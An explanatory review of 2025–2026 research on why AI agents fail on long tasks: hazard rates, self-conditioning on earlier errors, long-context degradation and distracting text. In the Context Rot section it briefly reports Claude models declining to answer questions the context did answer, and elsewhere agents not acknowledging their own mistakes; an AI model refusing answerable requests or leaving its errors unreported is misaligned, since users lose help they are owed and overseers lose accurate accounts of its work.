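The hazard rate is the chance that a model fails in the next stretch of a task, given that it hasn't failed so far. If models wore down, the hazard rate would rise as the task went on. It would stay constant if every stretch were equally risky, and fall if getting through the early part made later failure less likely.

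In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed that the rate at which an AI agent fails during a task is roughly constant. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, would be its half-life. A model that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The theory also predicts that a model's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, that would be 19 minutes, and METR had measured 15.

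People succeeded at long tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better than models at correcting earlier errors. He also pointed out that the human data pooled people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

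Ord changed his mind in February 2026. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. It gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*)

where λ sets the overall time scale and *k* sets how the hazard changes. The rate is constant if *k* = 1, falls if *k* is less than 1 and rises if *k* is more than 1. As Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports, Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. A model that completes half of its one-hour tasks would then complete about 35% of two-hour tasks, not 25%. On this reading, models do the opposite of tiring.

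The shape of the curve matters most for high reliability. A model with a 27-hour horizon and a constant hazard rate should succeed 99% of the time on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. If *k* is 0.6, the limit is about a minute and a half. METR's type of curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull, but Ord notes that their estimates of the task length a model can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20. He concludes that such estimates are deeply uncertain.

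But a falling curve doesn't show that the hazard falls within any task. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. On 50 of them it has a 50% chance of failing in each hour, and on the other 50 it has a 5% chance. In the first hour, 25 hard tasks and 2.5 easy ones fail on average, a pooled rate of 27.5%. That leaves 25 hard tasks and 47.5 easy ones. In the second hour, another 12.5 hard tasks and about 2.4 easy ones fail, which is 20.5% of those remaining. The pooled rate falls by 7 points because more of the hard tasks failed in the first hour, leaving a larger share of easy ones, even though the failure rate for each task stayed the same.

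Ord mentioned this problem in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve like METR's, unless it is very steep, is compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task, given a suitable mix of easy and hard tasks. Making the curve more precise with more data of the same kind can't determine which of these is happening.

Comparing repeated runs of a task with single runs of tasks twice as long can show whether the hazard changes during a task. In the example, the model completes 72.5% of one-hour tasks. It completes the same one-hour task twice in a row 25% of the time if the task is hard and about 90% of the time if it is easy, or 57.6% on average. If two-hour tasks have the same mix of difficulty and the hazard is constant, the model also completes 57.6% of those, because two hours of one task are as risky as one hour done twice. It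 would complete fewer if the hazard rose during a task and more if the hazard fell. Zhao shows that, in general, two runs of a task of length *t* both succeed as often as one run of a task of length 2^(1/*k*) × *t*.

Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard in any model. In the first release, Zhao found evidence of a rising hazard for all five leading models, even when comparing only runs started at different times, which are less likely to share a technical fault. In the second release, five leading models allowed this comparison, and Zhao found evidence of a rising hazard for three of them. When Zhao restricted the second release to tasks that people had been timed completing, there was no longer evidence of a rising hazard for any of the ten leading models.

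Even a clear result would not prove wear, because a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for a model from the first minute. The test assumes instead that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on for longer. Zhao accepts both readings and recommends an experiment in which models attempt the same task at several lengths, many times each. METR's data can't be used for this because each task has only one length. For now, the claim that hazards fall within tasks is no longer supported, and there is some weak evidence that they rise.

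### The effect of a model's own errors

Experiments that score every step can test for wear more directly. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Each step was trivial, and the task required no planning or knowledge beyond the list. A turn counted as correct if the model made the right change to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so one error did not count against every later turn.

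All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, kept its running total correct through 15 turns in fewer than half of its attempts. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so a constant error rate compounding over many turns could not fully explain the failures.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. When they made the record flawless, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start because the text was longer. When they put errors into the record, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, and it fell more with more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. They propose that training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and that a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. Larger models could go on for more turns but were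 no less prone to self-conditioning.

The clearest case of something like wear in a language model is when mistakes left in its context impair its later work. Unlike fatigue, this extra harm depends on the mistakes rather than the amount of work. A hundred correct answers do less damage than a hundred answers that include mistakes, while a person who has worked all night without a mistake is still tired.

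The effect disappeared in models that reason at length before they answer. Reasoning also let models complete much longer tasks in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps without reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, completed over 100, and GPT-5 with reasoning completed over 2,100. Leading models now usually reason before acting, so self-conditioning in this simple form probably matters less than it did in 2025.

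In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) measured several skills separately within one long task. A small model, Qwen3 8B, with reasoning turned off, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to write a running count, copy a code, add two numbers and flag the code if it had appeared before. Across 20 runs (8,000 steps), it never got the count wrong, and its errors in copying and adding stayed roughly stable. But the chance of a first error in spotting repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

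The later lookups were harder, so this drop in one skill while the others held up may not be wear. Codes that recurred after 150 or 300 steps could only appear late in the run, and the model missed many of them. For codes that recurred after 5 or 40 steps, it missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. The increase in false alarms is the best remaining candidate for wear. The model wrongly flagged a new code once in the first half of the runs and 39 times in the second, but by then it had many more old codes to confuse with the new ones.

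Serval also added 10 to the count in one of the model's past answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number without correcting it. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before each message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in every run. The model could still count, but it had been counting from the wrong number.

### Recovery in real tasks

In real work, an agent is more likely to misunderstand a program than to get a total wrong, and it may get feedback that exposes the error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 runs by agents built on models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families. In each run, human annotators marked the first decision that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and that led away from a solution.

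After a first mistake, agents failed to complete the task in 69.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong. When they did acknowledge a mistake, it was usually after an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught their first mistake about one time in seven.

Mistakes also came in clusters. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. For agents operating a computer through a command line, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of this gap may come from the same mixing of easy and hard tasks that makes the hazard curves hard to interpret. An agent on a task beyond its ability makes many mistakes, so each one predicts the next without causing it. But AI judges that read the full runs attributed a growing share of the mistakes to earlier ones. The share they considered new fell from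 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third.

Errors that come in bouts are one possible sign of fatigue. But people return to normal performance between lapses without outside help, while the agents' recovery depended on feedback from their environment. Software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the problem. Command-line agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time, because they had less feedback on whether a fix had worked. The overall figure of 69.5% mostly reflects the command-line tasks, which made up about three quarters of the runs.

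About 43% of the failed runs had no single decisive mistake, and Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as building up gradually. Slow wear could cause this pattern, but so could a task that was too hard throughout.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs by teams of cooperating agents back to the errors that caused them. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, long before the failure became visible. If the agents had failed because they wore down, these errors should have tended to come late. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the end, and in most of those no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

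Some of this follows from the method. The researchers looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure, which favors early origins, and they studied only failed runs, which leaves out most of the cases where an agent noticed an error and fixed it. Claude, an AI model, did the annotation. People had labeled the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 37 of these Claude placed the origin earlier than that mistake.

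Wang and colleagues also assessed whether returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough, which is close to testing whether rest would help. They judged that it would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

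## How long inputs lower performance

A long prompt can lower a model's performance even if the model has made no mistakes and done no earlier work. Three common explanations are that attention has to cover more text, that the position of a piece of information affects whether the model uses it, and that training includes few very long examples.

### Attention spread thin

When a model produces a token, each attention layer gives every earlier token a relevance score. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights, which add up to one. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results.

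Suppose one token holds the needed information and scores 10 points higher than each of *n* other tokens, which all score the same. Its weight is

*e*^10 / (*e*^10 + *n*)

Since *e*^10 is about 22,000, this token gets as much attention as 22,000 of the others combined. That is 96% of the attention when there are 1,000 other tokens, 69% when there are 10,000, 18% when there are 100,000 and 2% when there are a million. Researchers call this decline attention dilution, and it happens even if none of the other tokens are misleading.

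*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) states that if the gap between the scores of useful tokens and other tokens stays fixed, the weight on the useful tokens shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of tokens. The gap must grow with the logarithm of *n* to hold that weight steady. In the example, a gap of about 17 points would keep the weight at 96% among a million tokens. Models can learn larger gaps, and they compute many sets of attention weights at once, so the example shows why length could lower performance but not by how much.

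Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues tested dilution directly in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026). They trained a small model (0.6 billion parameters) to read a collection of documents and give the code of the one that answers a query. Its accuracy fell from 95.8% with about 45,000 tokens of documents to 0.2% with about a million tokens (10,000 documents). As the collection grew, the right document's share of one attention layer's output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. Some parts of the attention mechanism still ranked the right document first more often than the model named it, so the model was losing information it had partly located.

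Gollapudi and colleagues then scaled the attention scores with the logarithm of the number of documents and made some layers attend to only a selection of them. Success at a million tokens rose from 0.2% to 20.0%. That is still far below 95.8%, but an ordinary search model, which compares the query with each document separately, also fell from 95.5% to 20.2%. Most of the remaining loss therefore probably comes from having many more similar documents to choose from. These results are good evidence that dilution causes failures in a small model working far beyond its training lengths, but weaker evidence about large commercial models, whose attention weights outsiders can't inspect.

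### Position and training

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* that models used information best when it was at the beginning or end of the prompt. Some newer models still show this pattern. *General Decision Models* (2026) grouped questions by where the supporting sentence appeared in texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 were least accurate when that sentence was near the middle.

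One likely reason is that the first few tokens are the only ones that every later token can attend to. According to *FocuSFT* (2026), models learn to use them as "attention sinks", which absorb attention when nothing else seems relevant. That leaves less attention for the content. The paper's training method raised the share of attention on content from 13.5% to 41.4%, so how attention is divided depends at least partly on training.

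Training may also leave models unprepared for very long inputs. Few documents run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that the computing time for standard attention grows with the square of the input's length. The model built by Gollapudi and colleagues collapsed at around ten times its training length, which fits this explanation. For most commercial models, the explanation is conjecture because developers rarely publish how much long text they train on.

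Training on longer inputs can itself lower performance. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compared long-context and short-context versions of the open models Phi-3 and OLMo 3. The long-context versions did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons.

### Context Rot

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) made the problem widely known. Chroma sells software that finds relevant text so that a model has less to read, so it benefits if people believe that long inputs are harmful. However, it published its code, and its main experiments used about 194,000 model calls.

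The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They hid a sentence in a text and asked a question that the sentence answered. They kept the question and the sentence the same while adding more surrounding text, so the only added difficulty was having more to search. Performance fell as the text got longer, and it fell faster when the question and the sentence were less similar. With short texts, the better models could match even the less similar pairs. The content of the surrounding text also affected performance. Unlike the studies of the middle of the prompt, this test found no notable effect from the sentence's position across 11 placements.

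A second experiment paired each of 306 questions with either a full chat history of about 113,000 tokens or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Reasoning before answering improved scores on both versions but didn't eliminate the difference.

Claude models had the largest performance gap between the short and long versions, mostly because they declined to answer when unsure. One question asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. Claude Sonnet 4 incorrectly replied that the chat history did not give the dates. The relevant evidence was already picked out in the short version, so this experiment measures the combined effect of having to find the evidence and having more text.

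In a third experiment, models had to copy out a list of up to 10,000 words in which one word differed from the rest. All of them got worse as the list grew. On one list of 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B stopped copying and wrote "I'm going to take a break", then wrote about going to the beach. It had probably lost track of the task and was producing familiar text rather than showing exhaustion. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke down on the same task without sounding tired, producing a string of hyphens in one case and a fragment of a news address in another. The output in this experiment grew with the input, so the models' own earlier mistakes may also have contributed to the decline.

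Chroma's experiments show that models perform worse on simple tasks when the input is longer. Chroma did not try to explain the declines, and most of its experiments can't distinguish failure to find the evidence from failure to use it.

### Finding the evidence and using it

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested retrieval separately from problem-solving. They split short problems into evidence and a question, put the evidence at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, and inserted filler between them. In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the evidence and question word for word, and counted a single wrong character as a failure.

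With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems exactly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy in solving them was 24.2% lower than with the short prompt. On the simplest task, adding three numbers from a list of 50, about 7,000 tokens of filler lowered Llama's score by 59 points, from 96%, while its recitation score fell by only 8 points.

Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. In one problem, *x*1 was 100 and *x*2 equaled *x*1. With 25,000 spaces in the prompt, the model worked out that *x*2 was 100, then said it could not continue because it did not have the value of *x*2.

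They next blocked the two open models from attending to the filler. The models could attend only to the evidence and the question, as in the short prompt, but the evidence was now further from the question. The table gives the clean scores and how many points they fell with 30,000 tokens blocked.

| Task | Llama clean score (%) | Llama drop | Mistral clean score (%) | Mistral drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
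| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0 | 50.0 | 66.0 | 34.0 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 86.1 | 19.6 | 64.5 | 15.1 |
| General knowledge, four options | 62.8 | 21.1 | 53.8 | 11.8 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 50.0 | 34.8 | 7.9 |

Accounting for guessing changes the order. Llama lost more than half of its margin over chance on the general-knowledge questions but less than a quarter of its score in mathematics, and it could hardly program any more.

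Dilution can't explain these drops, because the blocked tokens received no attention. That leaves the distance between the evidence and the question. Du and colleagues suggest that training biases models toward certain positions, but they didn't test this. Distance isn't the whole explanation either, because scores still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral when they put the blank space before the evidence, keeping the evidence and question side by side. They didn't block attention in that version, so dilution may have played a part.

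A model that can recite a passage when asked may still overlook it when solving a problem. "Perfect retrieval" on the recitation test therefore means only that the model could retrieve the evidence, not that it did so while working on the answer.

Larger models of the time were much less affected. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points in mathematics, 3.1 in programming and 1.0 in general knowledge, but nothing on the adding task. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points in mathematics. The exception was a Claude model that fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on the general-knowledge questions. That is below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

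A long prompt lowered Mistral's performance in mathematics but left its capability intact. The model's score fell from 70.6% to 35.5% when Du and colleagues added 26,250 tokens of essays to the prompt. The score recovered to 66.7% when they had the model first recite the relevant text and then solve the problem in a new prompt containing only that recitation.

### Retrieval gets worse after reasoning

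Length doesn't affect all skills equally. In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) gave models with 7 or 8 billion parameters a long list of numbered entries, each with a random string. In one version of the task, the prompt gave an entry's number and the model had to return its string. In the other, the model first had to solve an algebra problem to find the number.

The models' accuracy on the algebra stayed high at every length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, but their retrieval was much worse after they had reasoned. On lists shorter than 64,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B returned the right string 80.6% of the time when it was given the number and 27.1% when it had to work the number out. On longer lists, the figures were 25.5% and 2.2%. Qwen3-8B, in its reasoning mode, fell from 72.9% to 53.4% on the shorter lists and from 37.0% to 14.9% on the longer ones.

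A wrong number could not explain most of these failures. In another test, Whitecross and Rahimi took problems where the model had solved the algebra correctly, stopped the model as it began to look up the entry, and gave it the right number and the exact start of the line. The model only had to copy the rest of the line. Llama still got the string right only 40.7% of the time on the shorter lists. In one case, Qwen3-8B produced the same wrong string it had produced without help.

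In reasoning mode, Qwen3-8B wrote only about 400 more tokens than it did for a direct lookup, few compared with the thousands in the list. The kind of text therefore seems to matter more than the amount. Whitecross and Rahimi hypothesize that the related numbers a model writes while reasoning interfere with copying.

Du and colleagues found that performance on mathematics also fell, which seems to conflict with these results. But they put filler between the facts and the question, while the algebra problems here were short and in one piece. A model can evidently calculate well in a long context when the information it needs is close together.

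Whitecross and Rahimi also trained models to mark where they needed to quote from the context, and software then restricted the models to exact quotations. On long lists, the Qwen version's success rate at retrieval after reasoning rose from 7.5% to 86.3%, though no training example was longer than about 10,000 tokens. So, at least for copying, models can improve on very long inputs without training on very long examples.

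### Shorter reasoning

Added text can also make a model reason less. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models 400 competition mathematics problems, either alone or after a long passage from Shakespeare's plays.

| Model | Accuracy alone (%) | Accuracy after Shakespeare (%) | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
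| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |

Across the five models, those that shortened their reasoning more always lost more accuracy. But on a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini's accuracy fell by less than a point even though it used 74% fewer reasoning tokens when the question followed an unrelated one in the same chat. In a closer study of 30 mathematics problems, accuracy fell mostly on those of medium and high difficulty.

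Most of the missing reasoning was the model checking its answer. With the added text, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer only 12% sooner, but its reasoning after that answer was 36% shorter. Rodionov and colleagues also cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and had the model continue from there under different conditions. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with no added text and 46% with 16,000 tokens of it. With the added text, it also wrote "wait", which often begins a second look, about half as often.

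This behavior resembles a tired person putting in less effort, but the causes and remedies differ. The models had done no tiring work beforehand, and adding only a few hundred tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on easier problems. The sleep-deprived volunteers studied by Lo and colleagues reported less energy and more effort, while Qwen3-32B became more confident. Adding text increased the share of the same partial solutions that received its top confidence rating from 62% to 90%.

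Encouragement can restore some of a tired person's performance, but it helped only some of the models that Rodionov and colleagues tested. When asked for maximum effort, gpt-oss-120b wrote about 14% more both with and without the added text, so the added text still halved the length of its reasoning, and its accuracy did not recover. Gemma's accuracy partly recovered, from 67.0% to 70.9%, as did Qwen's, from 67.8% to 70.5%.

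More reasoning doesn't fully restore accuracy. The researchers took Gemma's reasoning from the Shakespeare condition and added an instruction to check everything again. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the Shakespeare text still in the prompt, and to 71.8% with it removed, close to the 72.7% Gemma scored on the problems alone. They also trained a small model, Olmo 3, on examples with irrelevant text. Its reasoning returned to nearly normal length, but the model still scored 93.8% with added text and 96.1% without. The added text must therefore make the reasoning less effective as well as shorter.

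The shorter answers may come from training. The version of Olmo 3 that had not been trained to reason at length wrote longer answers when text was added, while all the reasoning versions wrote shorter ones. Rodionov and colleagues do not explain what happens inside the model.

### How much of the effect remains in late 2026

The strongest models can now find a stated piece of information in very long inputs almost without error. In the MRCR test, a model must pick out one particular reply from a long conversation with several similar requests. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that with eight such requests the model scored 100.0% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on those of 512,000 to a million. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 91.5% to 73.8% between the same ranges.

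Tasks that require using the whole input are harder. On GraphWalks, a model must trace connections through a network described in the prompt. According to the website Agentpedia, Claude Mythos 5's score fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 85.9 to 68.1. Part of that decline occurs because the task itself gets harder, since a longer prompt describes a larger network.

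*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) compared three uses of a long input in 30 models. Recall means finding a fact in the text. State tracking means following a series of changes, such as where balls end up when someone swaps the cups covering them. Pattern learning means predicting something new from many examples, such as a chess player's next move from a record of past games. Recall scores hardly changed with length, but between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens some models lost up to 80% of their score on state tracking and pattern learning. At 512,000 tokens, leading models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 often did no better than simple baseline strategies at tracking cups, piles of coins or orders in a market.

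The state-tracking results overstate the effect of length because a longer game has more swaps, and missing one can make the final answer wrong. Yen and colleagues also told models not to solve these tasks with code and limited the length of their output. One Qwen model listed the swaps one by one and reached the output limit around swap 817. A model with access to a command line could write a short program to track the swaps.

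Pattern learning is better evidence, because more examples should make prediction easier. Scores rose at first in some models but fell as the input grew further, so something about the length outweighed the benefit of the extra information. The study did not include GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear whether that model's progress in recall extends to these tasks.

Length has little effect in some tests. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 71% at 200,000 tokens to 60% at 922,000, while GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed between 38% and 44%. Neither change was statistically significant. *LongSocialBench* (2026) tested 18 models on 94 real online discussions and found that accuracy fell by only 0.07 points per additional 1,000 tokens. The models scored about 28 points below people, and length could explain little of that gap.

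Task difficulty may explain much of the disagreement. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on inputs of 128,000 tokens or more. Several did well on the basic tasks, but all did far worse as the tasks became harder. A high score on an easy search through a long document is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model will handle difficult work with the same document.

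Developers also reduce the problem by keeping less text in the model's context. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes when its context fills up and search the earlier text when it needs a detail. It then doesn't have to read all the earlier text at every step, but it can miss a detail if it searches for the wrong thing.

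## How irrelevant and misleading material lowers performance

Distractors, which range from a stray sentence to a large set of search results, can do different amounts of harm at the same length, depending on what they say. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) kept the total amount of added text constant and found that models did worse with a mixture of distractor types than with any single type, a difference that length can't explain.

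### Kinds of distractor

The following problem is adapted from *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Elsa has 5 apples, and Anna has 2 more apples than Elsa. How many apples do Elsa and Anna have together? The answer is 12, and none of the text added in the table changes it.

| Kind of distractor | Example |
|---|---|
| Neutral filler | nwz qzdk cpnt vuodmf |
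| Unrelated fact | The shoe size of Anna's neighbor is 8. |
| Related but useless fact | Liz has 4 apples. |
| Suggestion of a wrong answer | A classmate says that Elsa and Anna have 7 apples together. |

The example would not work if the question were "How many apples do they have together?", because Liz's apples would then be relevant and 16 would be a reasonable answer.

*DAGGER* (2026) calls facts like Liz's apples, which involve the same kind of object but belong to someone else, "related entity distractors". A model can discard a shoe size by its topic alone, but to ignore Liz's apples it has to keep track of whose apples the question is about. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of school mathematics problems in Bangla, adding two related but useless details to a problem lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%.

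Related text can also help. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". When the prompt also stated that the primary language of Russia is Russian, the model's top choices shifted to words such as "Spanish". The added sentence contained nothing about Argentina, but it showed what kind of answer would fit. (Text that an attacker plants is a separate problem, because the attacker can adapt it to the model.)

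### One irrelevant sentence

Shi and colleagues started this line of research on modern language models. They took 100 grade-school mathematics problems and created many versions of each by adding one irrelevant sentence. When OpenAI's code-davinci-002 wrote out its steps, it solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. Accuracy fell further when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem (63.1%) than when it was on another topic (80.7%).

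Part of this drop comes from how the researchers chose the problems. They kept only those that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, which raises the score without added sentences, so even a harmless rewording would probably have lowered it a little. Only 6% of the problems were solved no matter which sentence was added, but each problem had about 40 versions, and one wrong answer was enough to exclude it.

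The model had mostly kept its ability to solve these problems. When Shi and colleagues collected 20 solutions to each altered problem and took the most common answer, accuracy rose from 72.4% to 88.1%. At least one of the 20 solutions was correct for 99.7% of the problems. Telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy to 77.8%.

### Lost in the Noise

Lee and colleagues tested seven reasoning models on 11 sets of tasks. These covered answering questions from documents, reasoning, using tools, and "alignment", which here included tests for social bias and signs of a survival instinct. The models received each task alone, after random documents, after random chat histories, or with "hard negatives", which are texts that resemble the question but don't help answer it. Some hard negatives came with the original tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the others, with instructions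 to make the problem harder without changing the correct answer. A model also checked these texts, so a few may still have changed the problem.

Lee and colleagues report drops of up to 80% in their abstract, but this figure depends on an unusual average, the harmonic mean. It is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals (1 divided by each score), so a single score near zero lowers it sharply. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the harmonic mean fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard negatives, largely because its score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of the same 11 scores fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

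The table gives ordinary averages for all seven models, calculated from the paper's scores.

| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 67.3 | 60.8 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 63.5 | 54.4 | 53.8 | 40.5 |
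| Qwen3 4B | 62.7 | 49.0 | 51.4 | 40.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 |

On this measure, hard negatives lowered every model's score by 15 to 24 points, and random documents lowered it by 6 to 14. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest clean score and the largest drop with hard negatives.

The averages combine effects that vary widely by task and model. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.0% to 33.0% on questions that require facts from several documents, but only from 87.7% to 83.2% on competition mathematics. Most distractors were over 12,000 tokens long, but those for the mathematics problems were much shorter, so length may explain some of this difference. On the multi-document questions, gpt-oss-120b fell only from 77.0% to 72.4%. Such different declines in two strong models suggest that details of the test setup also affected the results.

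On a test of social bias, random documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 94.0% to 90.0%, random chats lowered it to 84.0%, and hard negatives lowered it to 60.5%. Lee and colleagues conclude that random text is enough to make models misaligned, but the evidence they cite is the drop to 60.5%, which came from hard negatives rather than random text.

### Why more reasoning can fail to help

Lee and colleagues also sorted pairs of questions and distractors into five groups by how similar the two texts were. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the extra reasoning apparently went to text that looked relevant. However, this comparison can't isolate the effect of similarity, because the most similar distractors were probably mostly hard negatives, many of which Gemini had written to cause confusion.

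By contrast, Rodionov and colleagues found that passages of Shakespeare shortened models' reasoning. The two results are compatible because a document that resembles the question gives the model something to examine, while Shakespeare contains nothing it can use in a mathematics problem.

Reasoning about a distractor can do harm because whatever the model writes becomes part of its context. In one problem from Shi and colleagues, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, and the model must calculate how much she spends on soap in a year. The researchers added a sentence about her neighbor buying shampoo every 10 months. The right answer is $48. With one prompting method, the model wrote that Maria buys soap every 10 months and calculated $960. With another, it repeated the sentence about the neighbor and didn't use the 10 in its calculation, but still got $96. *How Is LLM Reasoning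 Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that distractors affected both the steps a model chose and its arithmetic.

Agents have more opportunities to build on a distractor. Lee and colleagues found that giving models tools such as a search function and a calculator improved their performance on clean tasks but made it worse when there were distractors. They suggest that a misleading document leads to a poor search, which brings in more irrelevant documents.

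To test whether longer reasoning goes with worse answers, the researchers generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate for every model and test they examined. Without distractors, longer answers were better on some tests and worse on others. Comparing answers to the same question rules out the explanation that harder questions need longer answers. But a mistake may come first and cause the model to write more while reasoning about it, so cutting the reasoning short might not help.

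Training can reduce the problem. For Qwen3 4B with hard negatives, the harmonic mean was 24.6 before training. Rewarding the model for right answers raised the score to 31.5, and adding a reward for picking out the useful information raised it to 33.4. Lee and colleagues emphasize the second reward, but in this case the first accounted for most of the gain. Training the model to imitate worked examples lowered its score to 16.7.

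### Answers that flip in both directions

Newer models look much more robust on average. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of invented words before questions from four tests. gpt-5.5's score changed by less than one point on each test, although many individual answers changed. Invented words are a milder test than the sentences used in 2023, because they contain no facts a model could misuse.

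Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in the clean condition. Adding a distractor makes 8 of those answers wrong and 7 of the other 20 right, so the score falls to 79. That one-point drop is smaller than the usual effect of paraphrasing, but 15 answers have switched between right and wrong. Someone relying on one of the 80 originally right answers had a one in ten chance of it becoming wrong. The average shows only the difference between losses and gains, so it would be the same if the model had lost one right answer and changed nothing else.

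Some answers would also change if the model simply ran again on the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran each question 20 times without the invented words and 20 times with them, and compared how often the model was right. They averaged the size of the change over all questions, ignoring its direction:

instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_*N*|) / *N*

Here Δ is the change in a question's success rate and *N* is the number of questions. For gpt-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the result was 4.6 points. The researchers estimated that chance alone would produce 2.2 points, leaving 2.4 points beyond chance.

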